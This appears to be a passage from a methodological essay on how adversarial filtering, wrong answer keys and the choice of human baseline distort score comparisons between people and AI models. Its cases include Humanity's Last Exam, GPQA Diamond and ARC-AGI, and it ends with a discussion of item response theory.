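People lost 13.1 points on AddSent but 3.4 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang attribute most of the difference to AddSent's rule of counting the worst result. A group of people that erred at random on 3% of readings would get at least one of five identical copies of an item wrong about 14% of the time. When people got an AddSent item wrong after answering the original correctly, they took their answer from the added sentence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 96.6% for models.

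Counting the worst result lowered the scores of people and models by about 10 points each. The gap between them was about 43 points on both tests, compared with 17 points on the original questions. The distracting sentence itself caused nearly all of that increase, so this is good evidence of a real weakness in the models of 2017.

A model's low score on items chosen to defeat it is poor evidence about later models. Bowman took the last three rows of the table from Jia and Liang and from Zhou and colleagues, and pointed out that the error rate had already roughly halved by 2019, yet papers were still citing Jia and Liang's 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick it or a similar model.

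The size of the improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. Zhou and colleagues used files with 3,560 questions for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent, although Jia and Liang had started from 1,000 questions. If Zhou and colleagues averaged over every question in the files, their scoring was more lenient than counting one result for each original question.

A higher score can also come from learning the trick behind a test. Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on paragraphs with a distracting sentence added, and its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed the false answers and moved the distracting sentence to the start of the paragraph. On this version of the test, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the model without the extra training.

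Newer models are not always more robust. Marcus (2024) found in *Power in Numbers* that one added sentence cut the score of ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, from 83.9 to 29.2. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) added whole misleading paragraphs to questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4 held up better than the other models tested, but four such paragraphs still lowered its score from 91.1 to 77.0.

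Scores have also risen on tests filtered against more recent models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took models' low scores on the filtered questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* as a sign of a significant gap between models and human experts. The best score at the time was 8%, but by late 2026 leading models were scoring several times higher.

Models have improved a lot since early 2025, but selection probably exaggerates the rise on this test. The early models started with low scores because the builders removed questions those models could answer. A new model with different weaknesses would score higher even if it were no better overall, much as RoBERTa gained 48 points over BERT on ANLI's first round. Adversarial selection can therefore make models look too weak when a test is new and progress look too fast afterwards.

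### Filtering with repeated runs or several models

One reply to these problems is for builders to filter more carefully, by running the adversary several times on each item or using several adversaries.

Filtering on repeated runs reduces the role of luck, but it can make the test less representative because it picks out the model's weaknesses more accurately. Suppose the builder in the 100-item example keeps an item only if the model fails it three times in a row. About 28 items remain, and the model is bad at nearly all of them. It scores about 19% on a fresh run, compared with 30% when the items are filtered on a single run, so the gap with the human grows from 20 points to 31.

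A more lenient rule has the opposite effect. If the builder discards only the items the model gets right three times out of three, about 72 items remain and the model scores 38% on a fresh run. Lin and colleagues used a rule of this kind for TruthfulQA, discarding the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. This may be one reason GPT-3's score on the filtered half was low but not zero.

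The effect of using several models depends on whether they share weaknesses. A second model in the example might also have an 82% chance of passing half the items and an 18% chance on the rest, but with weak items unrelated to the first model's. If the builder keeps only items that both models fail, each scores about 30% on a fresh run, the same as if it had been the only adversary. If the builder picks one of the two at random to test each item, each scores about 40%, so the lasting drop is half as large but affects both models. If the two models have the same weak items, picking at random doesn't help, and both score about 30%.

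Real models share many weaknesses. The randomly chosen adversaries in ANLI's second and third rounds were copies of RoBERTa trained from different random starting points. Because these copies scored below chance, Nie and colleagues concluded that writers had found faults common to this class of model. Other models also scored low on the second round. The adversaries scored 19.3%, a version of RoBERTa that had not trained on first-round items scored 24.2%, and BERT scored 28.9%.

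Jia and Liang also searched for ten-word strings, usually nonsense, that would confuse one particular model. Strings aimed at a combined version of BiDAF cut its score from 80.0 to 2.7, but it scored between 46.4 and 60.9 on strings aimed at three other models. The target mattered much less for the grammatical sentences of AddSent. BiDAF scored 34.2 on sentences chosen to defeat it and 37.4 to 39.1 on those chosen for the others. A filter that required several models to fail would therefore remove many of the nonsense strings but keep most of the grammatical sentences.

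Bartolo and colleagues recommend using several adversaries for this reason, and doing so should make comparisons between models fairer. It improves the comparison with people much less, because the items would still be selected for model failures but not for human failures. In the two-model example, the human scores 50% under every version of the filter, while both models score 40% or less.

Phang and colleagues think that combining varied adversaries may reduce the extra penalty for any one of them but would require much more computation. They do not expect it to reduce the share of items on which annotators disagree, because filtering favored those items whichever model was the adversary.

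## Wrong and ambiguous answer keys among the selected items

If an item's answer key is wrong, the builder records a model's correct answer as a failure and keeps the item. Any large pool contains a few wrongly keyed items. Adversarial selection makes them a much larger share of the final test than of the pool, because it removes most of the sound items and keeps nearly all the wrongly keyed ones.

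Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate items, or 3%, have wrong keys. The adversary model answers 85% of the other 970 items correctly, so about 145 correctly keyed items enter the test. On 5% of the wrongly keyed items, the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The remaining 28 or so also enter the test, where they make up 16% of the items. With a more accurate adversary model, fewer correctly keyed items enter the test and the share of wrong keys rises.

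| Adversary's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrongly keyed items kept | Share of the test with wrong keys | Score of a person who is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 145.5 | 28.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% | 63% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 28.5 | 75% | 25% |

In general, if w is the share of wrong keys in the pool, a is the model's accuracy on sound items, and g is how often it matches a wrong key, then

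share of wrong keys in the test = w(1 − g) / [w(1 − g) + (1 − w)(1 − a)]

As a approaches 100%, the second term in the denominator approaches zero and the share approaches 100%, because a perfect model can "fail" only the items with wrong keys.

As the last column of the table shows, a person who never made a mistake would score 97% on the full pool but only 84% or 63% on the filtered tests. A perfect model would get the same scores, so a reader who assumes the maximum is 100% will see room for improvement where there is none.

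Wrong keys can also favor people over the adversary. People sometimes share the misconception behind a wrong key and get credit for a wrong answer, but the filter has removed the items on which the adversary did the same. If people match 30% of the wrong keys in the 85% example, those matches add about five points to their score.

Error rates can be higher than 3%. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, cite an estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular test of mathematical word problems, are invalid. After other researchers corrected the test, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top. If 5% of a test's keys are wrong and the adversary is right on 95% of the sound items, about half of the items in the filtered test would have wrong keys.

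Truong and colleagues also propose a way to find bad items. Models with high total scores should do better on a sound item than models with low ones, so the method flags items where they do worse. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged items. The method is probably less useful on a newly filtered test, because almost every model fails almost every item and there is little pattern to analyze.

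### Items on which careful people disagree

An answer key can be unreliable even if nobody has made a mistake. Bowman notes that disagreements between annotators in language tasks often reflect differences of judgement rather than clear errors. Even a careful, well-qualified annotator will therefore differ from the majority on some items and be marked wrong on them. That annotator would score 0% on a test made up only of those items.

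Say an annotator differs from the majority on 8% of 5,000 items, and the test consists of those 400 items. The annotator will score 0%, although nothing is wrong with the annotator's reading. If 60% of other careful people favor the majority answer on each item, they will average 60%, while the majority vote of a large group will score close to 100%. Any of these three figures could be reported as the "human baseline".

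A model that favors the less popular reading is in the same position as Bowman's annotator, and adversarial selection collects the items where this happens. This may partly explain why Phang and colleagues found less agreement among annotators on items filtered with stronger models.

### How Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how these problems play out in a prominent test. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in *Nature*:

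1. A contributor entered a question with an answer and a detailed explanation. The system put it to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and to two more models if it contained no image. A question with a short written answer had to defeat all of them. A multiple-choice question could let one model through, in case of a lucky guess.
2. The system logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.
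3. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews and helped its author to improve it. This left about 6,000 candidates.
4. Organizers and expert reviewers approved the final questions. The first release, in January 2025, had 3,000, and the current public set has 2,500. The builders keep a further set private.

The check that answer keys were right was much looser than the check that models failed the questions. Phan and colleagues told reviewers that they did not have to verify an explanation fully if this would take more than five minutes. That is very little time for a question about hummingbird tail anatomy or Biblical Hebrew pronunciation. The team relied on a later "bug bounty", which invited the public to report errors, to catch what reviewers had missed.

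Contributors also had a reason to get questions past the models. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, the next 500 earned $500 each, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. An honest mistake in the answer key was enough for a question to pass the first step.

If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and 95% of those passed the models, then by the formula they would make up about 15% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough, because the 3% is an assumption and many attempts were probably revised versions of the same question. But the calculation shows that a small error rate among contributors could produce a large one in the test.

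### The missing human score

The *Nature* paper reports a marked gap between AI models and the "expert human frontier" on academic questions with definite answers. The models' scores are well documented, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. The builders say the scores are low partly by design, and they attribute the nonzero scores to chance variation in the models' answers. DeepSeek-R1, which was not used to filter the questions, scored 8.5% on those without images, so the difficulty was not limited to the models used in the filter.

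The paper reports no score for any group of people who took the test. The closest thing to one is an audit in which students from leading US universities worked through samples of the questions. The test's builders used the audit to find faulty questions, and published the rate of disagreement with the answer key but no human score.

The *Nature* paper does not report that experts score about 90% on HLE, though people still often repeat this claim. Its only 90% figure is for AI models, which now score above that on an older test called MMLU. No individual is an expert in all of HLE's more than 100 subjects, so a meaningful expert score would have to come from many specialists who each answered other people's questions in their own field. The audits below also cast doubt on the claim, because they suggest that even someone who always gave the right answer would score below 90%.

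### What the audits found

The builders audited the test in two rounds, each with a sample of 200 questions. They used the first round to identify common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding, and then removed or revised similar questions throughout the test. After the second round, they estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of the public questions. The sample size gives this estimate a margin of error of about five points either way. If the key is wrong whenever experts disagree with it, a perfect test-taker would score about 85%.

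FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, independently examined the chemistry and biology questions and criticized many of the answers. In response, the builders had several experts review each question in a set covering biology, chemistry and health, and let the question's author reply. This review found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25% when the builders counted every question on which even one expert dissented, which they describe as close to FutureHouse's result.

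The builders prefer the lower figure. They say that in several cases one reviewer knew of an important fact, such as a finding in a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, so outsiders can't confirm the answer in the literature. These are good reasons not to call a key wrong because one expert disputes it. But experts who took the test would lose the point for disagreeing with the key, without hearing the contributor's defense. The 25% figure is therefore at least as relevant as the 18% for predicting a human baseline.

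For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the decision. When a question seemed fixable, two groups of experts independently proposed corrections. The team confirmed 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain.

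Almost three-quarters is a poor estimate of the share of wrong keys, because many revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and many uncertain questions come from fields such as engineering and the humanities, where the team found answers hard to verify. A better estimate, based on the models' scores, is that about 26% of the questions had a revised problem or answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on those questions, a gain of 38 points, and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the full set of questions without images, a gain of about 10 points. If its score on the other questions didn't change, the revised ones make up about 26% of the set. Most of the other models' scores give a similar figure.

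One revised question shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong key from an ambiguous one. It concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model by letting a second model draft text that the first accepts or rejects piece by piece. The question asked what share of the draft would be accepted if both models were the same. The original answer was less than 100%, because computer chips introduce tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical answer, though an engineer could reasonably defend the original.

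The size of the models' gains is less certain than the existence of the problem. Zhai and colleagues used AI models to help find suspect questions and suggest repairs, which could have biased the new keys toward answers that models tend to give. They also work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. But human experts made the final decisions, and this bias is unlikely to explain gains of 30 to 40 points.

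### From 8% to 74.2%

In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on HLE, compared with o1's 8.0% in early 2025. Besides real progress and the effect of selection on the early scores, changed test conditions may account for part of the rise. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, while o1 could not. The builders have also revised the test since its first release, partly to remove questions that were easy to look up. They looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, then checked each one by hand. Scale Labs says that questions from a backup pool replaced some of those removed.

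How far Claude Fable 5.2 could improve on its 74.2% depends on how many answer keys are wrong. The builders' own audit implies that a model answering every question correctly would score about 85%. If a quarter of the keys are wrong, a fully correct model would score about 75%, which Claude Fable 5.2 has almost reached. It might even have missed some sound questions and made up the difference on faulty ones. In Zhai and colleagues' tests, models matched the original answers on 8% to 20% of the questions that needed a revised problem or answer. Some of those revisions only fixed notation, but a model can also match a wrong key by repeating the question writer's mistake or by having seen the published answer.

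The builders expected this problem. They wrote that leading models would eventually reach a "noise ceiling", and planned a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. They later released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original as a legacy test, according to its testing methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. That score can't be compared directly with the 74.2%, because the model and the questions were different and Artificial Analysis allows no tools on this test.

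Better answer keys would make it clearer how far a model is from a perfect score, but not how far it is from a human expert. The original claim that models were well below experts was easy to believe when they scored 8%. A model scoring 74.2% could be below a typical specialist or far above one, and the published results aren't enough to determine which.

### Whether expert authors can stand in for a baseline

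HLE's builders conclude that it gives "a clear measurement of the gap" between AI and human expertise because subject experts wrote the questions and other experts reviewed them. On this view, there is no need to test people, because every question comes with proof that some expert knows the answer.

If an answer key is correct, its author knew something that the adversary models failed to produce, and 2,500 questions with correct keys would show that human knowledge extended beyond those models' output on many points. A test that gave a few dozen people a random sample of the questions would not easily show this, since most of those people would know nothing about most of the subjects.

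But writing a question is much easier than answering someone else's. An author can start from a result that took months to find and work backwards to a question. The author also picks the topic, which a test-taker can't do. On average, each contributor supplied about two and a half of the public questions. Giving people a score of 100% on this basis means comparing one model's answers to all 2,500 questions with the answers of nearly 1,000 people, each tested only on their own questions.

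Other tests show how misleading this can be. The crowd workers who wrote questions against BERT for AdversarialQA knew the intended answers, yet other people scored only 63.9% on those questions, partly because the scoring required an exact match. In the review of HLE's biology, chemistry and health questions, at least one expert disputed the author's answer in a quarter of cases, even though the experts only had to check the answer, not find it themselves.

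Expert authorship therefore supports a claim about what humanity as a whole knew in early 2025, but not about how well an expert would do on the test, which is what readers usually take a human baseline to mean.

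## Items kept because humans had solved them

Humanity's Last Exam relied mainly on each question's author to show that the question had a correct answer. Other builders ask people who did not write the items to try them, and keep only the items that enough of these people solve. This check is sensible because a model's failure on an item means little if nobody else can answer it either, and a wrong answer key is less likely when several people have reached the same answer independently. But builders often also report these people's answers as the human baseline, which makes the baseline too high.

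### How the check raises the baseline

Suppose a pool has 50 easier items and 50 harder ones. Each person in a group has an 80% chance of solving each easier item and a 40% chance of solving each harder one, so the group averages 60%. One of them tries all 100 items and solves about 40 of the easier ones and 20 of the harder ones. The test builder keeps only those 60. The tester's score on the finished test is 100%, but another person from the same group would solve about 32 of the 40 easier items and 8 of the 20 harder ones, for a score of 67%.

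The check has made the test a little easier, which is why the fresh person scores 67% rather than 60%. The other 33 points are the tester's luck, another case of regression to the mean. In general, with one tester,

fresh score = m + v / m

where m is the group's average chance over the pool and v is the variance of its chances from item to item. Here m is 0.6 and v is 0.04. The table shows how other rules would work on the same pool.

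| Rule for keeping an item | Items kept | Testers' recorded score | Fresh person's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| One tester solved it | 60 | 100% | 67% |
| Both of two testers solved it | 40 | 100% | 72% |
| At least one of two testers solved it | 80 | 75% | 64% |

Some of what looks like luck in real people's results is personal knowledge. A chemist may solve an item because it covers their thesis topic. That chemist would solve it again on a retest, but most other chemists would not, so retesting the same people would hide part of the problem.

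A builder can also select items using both human and model results. If a person and a model each have a 60% chance of solving every item, and the builder keeps only items that the person solved and the model failed, the recorded gap is 100 points, but the expected gap with a new person and a new run of the model is zero.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA is a set of difficult four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, released in 2023. Experts who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even though they had web access and spent more than half an hour per question on average. AI developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert testers answered correctly and most of the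 non-experts got wrong.

This rule raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts' score. The benchmark catalogue labindex lists the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%, 16 points higher than on the full set, although Diamond is supposed to be the hardest part of GPQA.

Experts scored 81.3% on the Diamond questions. They would have scored 100% if both experts had answered every question correctly, so the builders must have applied the rule more loosely than the usual summary suggests. They may have counted an expert as agreeing with the key if the expert answered wrongly but later recognized a clear mistake. Discounting such mistakes raises the experts' score on the full set from 65% to 74%. If two experts tried each Diamond question and at least one was right every time, the 81.3% score means that both were right on about 124 questions and only one on the other 74.

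In September 2024, OpenAI recruited its own experts to answer the Diamond questions for comparison with its new model, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) said o1 surpassed these experts but didn't give their score in the text. A press report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts their score at just under 70%, and OpenAI has since cited an "expert baseline of 70%" for GPQA.

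Only the original testers' answers helped decide which questions entered Diamond. Some of those testers were still working towards a PhD, whereas OpenAI described its recruits as "experts with PhDs". That should have favored OpenAI's group, if anything, yet it scored about 11 points lower. Selection is the obvious explanation, but less time or a poorer match of subjects could also have lowered the group's score. OpenAI's announcement leaves out how many experts took part, how long they had, and whether they answered only questions in their own specialty.

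o1 scored 77.3%, about seven points above OpenAI's recruits and four points below the original testers, so whether it did better than human experts depends on which group is the baseline. The recruits' score is the better estimate of how experts do on these 198 questions because selection didn't inflate it, but the missing details make it less convincing.

Some researchers use a third baseline for Diamond, the human scores on the full set. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives the Diamond baseline as about 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. The choice of baseline no longer affects whether the best models outscore experts, since they had reached 93% to 94% on Diamond by June 2026.

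### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

Builders can also use human scores to select whole tasks. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks taken from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) explains that the builders of BIG-Bench Hard first removed tasks for practical reasons, such as having fewer than 103 examples or no human score. They then removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater.

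The selection rule therefore guaranteed that models would trail people on all 23 tasks. It probably also raised the human baseline slightly, since a task was more likely to be kept if its raters had been unusually careful or lucky.

Many of the comparisons reversed when researchers changed the prompt. The original scores came from asking models for an answer directly, while chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps first. With chain-of-thought prompting, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17, as *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (2024) recounts. The new prompt may not explain every win, because the tasks were selected using the best results reported at the time, and a newer model could have beaten the raters on a few of them anyway. Still, much of the original shortfall came from making models answer immediately.

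By 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that called for similar skills. They revised each task until two reference models, both versions of Google's Gemini, scored below 70%, whereas the earlier selection rule had compared models with human raters.

One task asked whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" was true. Making the expressions longer didn't make the task harder, because a reference model wrote a line of Python code to evaluate them. Kazemi and colleagues then replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which the code couldn't handle. They acknowledge that this may make it unfair to compare the reference models with others, but expect the problem to fade as newer versions of the reference models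 appear.

The best model, o3-mini, averaged 54.2% on the new tasks. Kazemi and colleagues' main results cover twelve models and random guessing but no people, so the 54.2% is not evidence that o3-mini did worse than people would. Many people would make mistakes or give up on one of the tasks, which involves repairing a table with 30 rows and 18 columns and then calculating statistics from it.

### The average person and the panel

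The researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests in 2019, and the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now runs it. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require almost no outside knowledge, and the foundation presents them as easy for people and hard for AI.

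Human scores depend on whether they measure the average person or count a task as solved when anyone on a panel solves it. On the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Individual scores were much lower in a study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks, as the LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* notes. Yet about ten people tried each task, and 98.8% of the tasks across both sets were solved by at least one of them, *H-ARC* (2024) reports.

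A panel's score can be close to 100% even when its members do badly. If ten people each have a 40% chance of solving a task, and their results are independent, at least one of them will solve it 99.4% of the time.

Groups of AI systems benefit in the same way. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks, while all the entries combined solved 49%. Comparing a human panel with a single model gives only the humans this advantage. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition in which eight human teams attempted 23 very hard questions. o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined.

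For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested 407 members of the public, who made 13,405 attempts at the candidate puzzles and succeeded in 62% of them. It kept a task only if at least two people had solved all or part of it within two tries, and later confirmed that each task in the evaluation sets had been solved by at least two people. After selection, 66% of attempts at individual grids succeeded, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues grouped the results by task. *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* (Johnivan, 2025), a press article, gave the human average as 60%.

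Selection raised the success rate on individual ARC-AGI-2 grids by only about four percentage points, because the rule was easy to meet. If only one in five people can solve a task, there is still a 62% chance that at least two people in a group of ten will solve it. GPQA Diamond's rule was much stricter. The larger problem with ARC-AGI-2 is the gap between the 60% to 75% success rate of typical attempts and the panel's collective 100%.

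In May 2025, the choice of human baseline didn't affect the verdict, because the best models scored about 3%. It matters now because the best score falls between the two baselines. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning system in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private tasks, well above the average person but still below the panel. The human average should apply to the private tasks too, because the builders matched human accuracy across the evaluation sets to within one percentage point.

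### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with small video games called environments. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. Ten members of the public tried each environment, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt.

A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level it completes,

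level score = (human baseline / model's actions)²

up to a cap that limits the reward for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that doesn't finish gets zero. The foundation then averages the levels, giving later ones more weight.

The foundation bases the human baseline only on people who completed the level. It ranks them by number of actions and takes the middle count, or the higher of the middle two. If three of ten people finish a level, the baseline is the second-lowest count of the three. At launch the standard was stricter, using the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

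In *momom2's Shortform*, the commenter momom2 objects that this defines humans as scoring 100% without analyzing what an average person would score. The objection is sound. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all 10 players solved one environment but only 6 of 12 solved another. Under the formula for models, the six who failed and anyone who finished slowly would have scored below 100% and lowered the human average.

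The objection does little to weaken the original finding, because the best model scored 0.5% at launch and the average person would have done far better even on the environment where half the people failed. The test conditions raise a more serious doubt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. People playing the games naturally remember what they were thinking a few moves earlier.

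Scores have since risen sharply. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% under the foundation's standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% under the standard setup and 100% with the software, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%.

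### Proof that an item can be answered

The builders argue in their defence that they need only show that people can solve the tasks. The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If untrained people have solved a task and a model can't, the model falls short of that definition, however many other people failed. *H-ARC* similarly argues that the results show human intelligence can in principle solve nearly any ARC task.

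Keeping only items that humans had solved is defensible because a few successes are enough to prove that a task is possible, even if the builders picked out those successes afterwards. The evidence is especially strong for ARC-AGI, where guessing a whole grid correctly is very unlikely. It is weaker for four-option questions like GPQA's, where two people guessing at random would both match the key one time in 16. Human successes also show that a perfect score is possible on each item, which nobody could assume for Humanity's Last Exam.

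But a few successes can't show how well people usually do. Measuring that requires counting every attempt, including failures, by people whose results weren't used to choose the items. The foundation goes beyond its own defence when it calls the ARC-AGI-3 environments "easy for humans" and concludes that people "reliably" solve them, because its rule could admit an environment that eight out of ten people failed.

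The definition also doesn't require any one person to have all the skills that a model must match. A system that scores 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 still fails some puzzles that at least two people have solved, so a gap remains by the foundation's standard. Yet it may solve more of the puzzles than almost any participant.

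## Placing humans and models on one scale with item response theory

A percentage score depends on which items are in the test. Exam boards have the same problem when students sit different versions of an exam, and many solve it with item response theory (IRT). IRT is a family of formulas that give the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. If one set of formulas fitted both people and AI models, researchers could estimate the difference in their abilities even from a test of unusually hard items.

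### The formulas

The simplest version is the one-parameter formula, also called the Rasch model:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so a test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If θ is 2 and b is 1, P is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%.

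The two-parameter formula adds the item's discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Discrimination, a, measures how sharply an item separates able test-takers from less able ones. If a is 2 rather than 1, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly instead of 73%, and one a unit below it has a 12% chance instead of 27%. If a is close to zero, everyone has a chance of about 50%. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the example of "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. Knowing more geography doesn't help with that question, so its discrimination is low.

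Researchers start with a table of right and wrong answers and search for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain it. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every chance of a correct answer unchanged. Abilities from two separate fits are therefore not comparable. To compare people with models, researchers need items that both have answered, and they must assume those items are equally difficult for both.

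### When choosing hard items does no harm

The one-parameter formula can be rearranged as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Subtracting the model's log-odds from a person's on the same item gives θ(person) − θ(model), because b cancels out. The difference is the same on every item, however hard.

Suppose a person has an ability of 2 and a model has an ability of 1.

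| Item difficulty | Person's score | Model's score | Raw gap | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (easy) | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 points | 1 |
| 1.5 (hard) | 62.2% | 37.8% | 24.5 points | 1 |
| 4 (very hard) | 11.9% | 4.7% | 7.2 points | 1 |

The gap in raw accuracy more than triples between the easy and hard items, then shrinks because both test-takers fail most of the very hard ones. The difference in log-odds is always 1, equal to the difference in ability.

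Suppose a builder has a pool of 900 of the easy items and 100 of the hard ones, on which the raw gap is 8.9 points. The builder runs the model once and keeps the items it fails, about 107 easy and 62 hard. On a fresh run of these items, the person scores 83.1% and the model 69.6%, so the raw gap grows to 13.5 points. An IRT analysis of the fresh answers would still put the difference in ability at about 1, because the formula treats items of the same difficulty as interchangeable and the filter therefore changes only the mix of easy and hard items.

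The fresh run is essential because the model scored zero in the recorded run. No finite ability best fits a score of zero, since a lower ability always fits better.

Some results fit neither the one-parameter nor the two-parameter formula. In an earlier example, people scored 95% on easy items and 80% on hard ones, while a model scored 97% and 50%. In log-odds, the model is 0.5 ahead on the easy items and 1.4 behind on the hard ones, but the one-parameter formula requires the difference to be the same on every item. The two-parameter formula lets the size of the difference vary with discrimination, but as long as discrimination is positive, either people or the model must be ahead on every item.

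When everyone answers the same items, the ability estimate under the one-parameter IRT formula depends only on the number of correct answers, so whoever has the higher raw score also gets the higher ability estimate. A one-parameter analysis of a filtered test can therefore rescale the raw gap between people and models but can't reverse it.

The two-parameter formula can reverse it because it gives more weight to items with high discrimination. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they make their mistakes on different items. On a test of two items with discriminations of 2 and 0.5, two test-takers who each solve a different item both score 50%, but the one who solves the more discriminating item gets 80% of the available weight and the other gets 20%.

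IRT is more useful when test-takers have answered different items. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compares it with simple averages when each system has answered only some of the items and the items differ in difficulty. Except on language tests, its data are simulated from the two-parameter formula. These simulations show that IRT can recover true abilities when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold for real people and models.

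### Scales for people and machines

Researchers can calibrate a shared scale using people's answers alone. Lalor, Wu and Yu did this for text understanding in 2016, then used the scale to compare language-processing systems with the human population, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026). A system's ability on such a scale is easy to interpret because it corresponds to a position among people. If human abilities follow a bell curve, a system one standard deviation above the human average is more able than about 84% of people.

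Item response theory can give a model a precise-looking position on a human scale even if the model makes quite different mistakes from people, so the position is no evidence that the scale suits the model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. They asked language models to predict a typical student's answers and placed the results on the students' scale. Gemini 3.0 Flash, in its reasoning mode, scored 1.35 standard deviations above the average student, but the items' order of difficulty for the model correlated only weakly with their order for the students (0.24). Because the model was told to imitate a student, the 1.35 doesn't measure how well it can subtract fractions.

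Gor, Daumé and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the skills of people and AI systems and the properties of items together, using answers from 155 people and about 70 AI systems. According to Takayama and Shimizu, this method gives each test-taker several skills, and an item's properties depend on its content. People can therefore be ahead of models on some kinds of item and behind on others, which a single scale rules out. However, there may be no overall answer to whether people or models are more able.

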